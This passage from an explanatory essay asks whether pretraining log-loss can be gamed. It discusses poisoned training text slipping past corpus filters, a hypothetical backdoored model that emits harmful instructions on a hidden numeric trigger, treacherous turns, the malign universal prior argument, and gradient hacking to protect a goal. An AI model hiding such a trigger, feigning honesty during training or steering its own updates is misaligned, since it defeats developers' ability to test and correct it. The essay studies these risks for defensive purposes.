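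Graf and colleagues suggest using information about where text came from. A developer could treat text that visitors add to a website separately from the site's own articles, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Comparing older and newer copies of a page would also show what someone had added. Many current filters score each page as a whole, so they may miss a planted passage in a good article. In simulations with one openly published set of filters, some planted text got through, though other developers' filters may work better or worse.

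*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping a proxy secret from adversaries who aren't superintelligent. For pretraining, this would mean hiding the data sources and filters, since everyone knows the loss function. Graf and colleagues note that openly documented corpora give an attacker more useful information. But openness also lets outsiders look for planted text, as DFRLab did with Common Crawl.

Further clean training weakened both planted opinions and language switching, which suggests that DFRLab goes too far in arguing that only complete retraining can fix a model once harmful text has affected its weights. But Hu and colleagues' result shows that a developer can't count on later training to remove planted behaviour, so filtering the corpus beforehand is still worthwhile.

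### Equal loss with different behaviour elsewhere

Even when all the text is honest, log-loss only measures predictions in contexts that occur in the data distribution, and an adversary inside the model could exploit this. Suppose models A and B make identical predictions in all those contexts, but B produces harmful instructions whenever a document contains a certain 40-digit number that never occurs in the distribution. The two models have exactly the same population loss, and testing them on more held-out text from that distribution would not reveal the difference.

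Strict propriety therefore doesn't favour A over B. *How likely are malign priors over objectives?* quotes a passage saying that the choice between models that behave alike in training depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to find some solutions rather than others, and that researchers understand these biases poorly. A simple network seems unlikely to learn a special response to one arbitrary number that it never sees, but the same reasoning doesn't rule out more natural differences, such as how a model behaves when a user gives it an unfamiliar kind of task.

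The example becomes adversarial if B predicts well in training because this helps it achieve some other goal later. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes two such cases. In the first, a treacherous turn, an AI does what people want while it is too weak to take over, then pursues its own goal. In the second, a hypothesis inside an ideal prediction method predicts well for a while so that people will rely on its later predictions.

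### The malign universal prior

The ideal method here is the Solomonoff prior (or universal prior). *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes it as covering all computer programs that could produce a given sequence, with more weight on shorter ones. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. To predict the next bit, the method keeps the programs that match the data so far and adds up their weights for each possible next bit.

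In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this method could be "malign". He assumes that some short programs simulate entire universes, because simple physical laws may take few bits to write down and the prior sets no limit on running time. He also assumes that some of these universes contain intelligent beings who make long-term plans and realise that people elsewhere might use the universal prior to make important decisions.

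The beings would also need a way to influence those decisions. A program that simulates their universe and reads out a sequence of bits from one place in it counts as a hypothesis about our data. The beings control what the hypothesis predicts by controlling what happens at that place. In a passage in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano describes how they might choose the place, taking into account what they can easily influence and what other civilisations are trying to influence. They would also choose whose data to imitate, partly based on how much they would gain from corrupting that person's predictions.

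The argument also requires the beings' program to have substantial weight. An honest program has to specify our universe and then pick out something in it, such as one particular camera. The beings target data that people will use for important decisions, so their program may need fewer bits to pick out the camera. They could then predict the data correctly until a decision they care about, and give a false prediction at that point.

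*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where people ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thought, and act on the prediction. Suppose the correct program is 1,000 bits long, the malign one is 990, and both have matched all the data so far. Because the malign program is 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight, so the predictor gives its false answer a probability of about 99.9%.

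This would barely change the log-loss. A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that a version limited to programs that are short and fast enough is guaranteed a total loss that exceeds that of any such program by at most the program's length in bits. With a 1,000-bit honest program, the extra loss is at most 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, over the entire sequence, which is less than a billionth of a nat per token over a trillion tokens. The one false answer in the example adds about 7 nats, which is well within the limit even though it might be the only answer that mattered.

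People disagree about whether the universal prior is malign. In the April 2025 post, Cole Wyeth says he used to be sceptical. He thought that if the ideal reasoner concludes it may be in a simulation whose creators will interfere, then perhaps we should take that possibility seriously too, and following its prediction would not mean falling for an attack. He says he has since changed his mind somewhat.

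*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* raises another doubt, about computing power. The beings are part of just one of the programs the predictor considers, so they have much less computing power than the predictor, yet they must understand it well enough to manipulate it. A commenter replies that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because algorithms for the same problem often vary enormously in efficiency. The commenter accepts that a malign hypothesis has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it.

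David Matolcsi argued in November 2024, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior and follows from a more general argument. If he is right, it could also affect other powerful reasoners, but only those that can consider beings with other aims and give them substantial weight.

### Why gradient descent is different

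Pretraining adjusts a single network in small steps rather than choosing the best of all possible programs. The network also does limited computation for each token, so it can't simulate an entire universe to make its predictions. A much smaller planner might fit in the weights, but gradient descent would have to build it gradually. Each partial version would have to lower the loss or develop as a side effect of something that did.

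Any deviation from honest prediction on the training text raises the expected loss, so gradient descent pushes against it. A planner with other aims would have to predict honestly throughout the corpus to avoid correction. But it could do that and act differently only after training, in which case the loss would create no pressure to remove the planner.

Training also favors an ability to plan only if it improves predictions, and some planning ability probably does. A model can better predict the next move in a chess game or the next reply in a negotiation if it works out what a person with a certain goal would do. This involves predicting many people with different goals, but it doesn't require the model to have a lasting goal of its own. Such a goal would take up some of the network's capacity without improving predictions, and weight decay would tend to shrink any weights that served only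 that goal.

These objections make a hidden planner less likely in pretraining than in Christiano's ideal predictor, but they don't rule one out. If the weights that support a goal also help with prediction, neither gradient descent nor weight decay would remove them. Training could also produce a bad result without any planner. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses the "wrong" prior, so the network generalises in ways people wouldn't endorse.

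*Goodhart Taxonomy* tentatively suggests another defence against adversaries, choosing a very simple proxy and optimising it so hard that adversaries have little control over what wins. For example, if people choose a plan only by how quickly it gets them to Mars, an adversary can't add a harmful step that slows it down. Garrabrant stresses that this defence isn't a good plan, only the best he has. Log-loss is a simple proxy that developers optimise very hard, so training should remove extra machinery that makes predictions worse, but it doesn't remove machinery that leaves predictions on the training text no worse.

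### Could a model steer its own training?

Gradient hacking is the idea that a model might influence its own updates to protect a goal. In reinforcement learning, a model can do this to some extent, because its actions affect which experiences it learns from. With teacher forcing, the text is fixed, and the model affects the update only through its calculations and predictions on that text. If it tried to protect a goal by predicting badly whenever that goal weakened, the bad predictions would raise the loss, and gradient descent would also adjust the weights that produced them. The goal could in principle survive if the weights reached a point where every small change towards removing it raised the loss. It is unclear how a model would reach such a point, since it would need detailed knowledge of its own weights, and gradient descent would be changing the protective mechanism as it formed.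 For pure pretraining, gradient hacking remains a theoretical possibility.

The claim that log-loss resists gaming therefore applies only to predictions on the text that developers score. The loss doesn't depend on a model's motives or on why someone wrote the text. To find out how a model behaves in contexts the text doesn't cover, developers have to test it there or study how it works internally.
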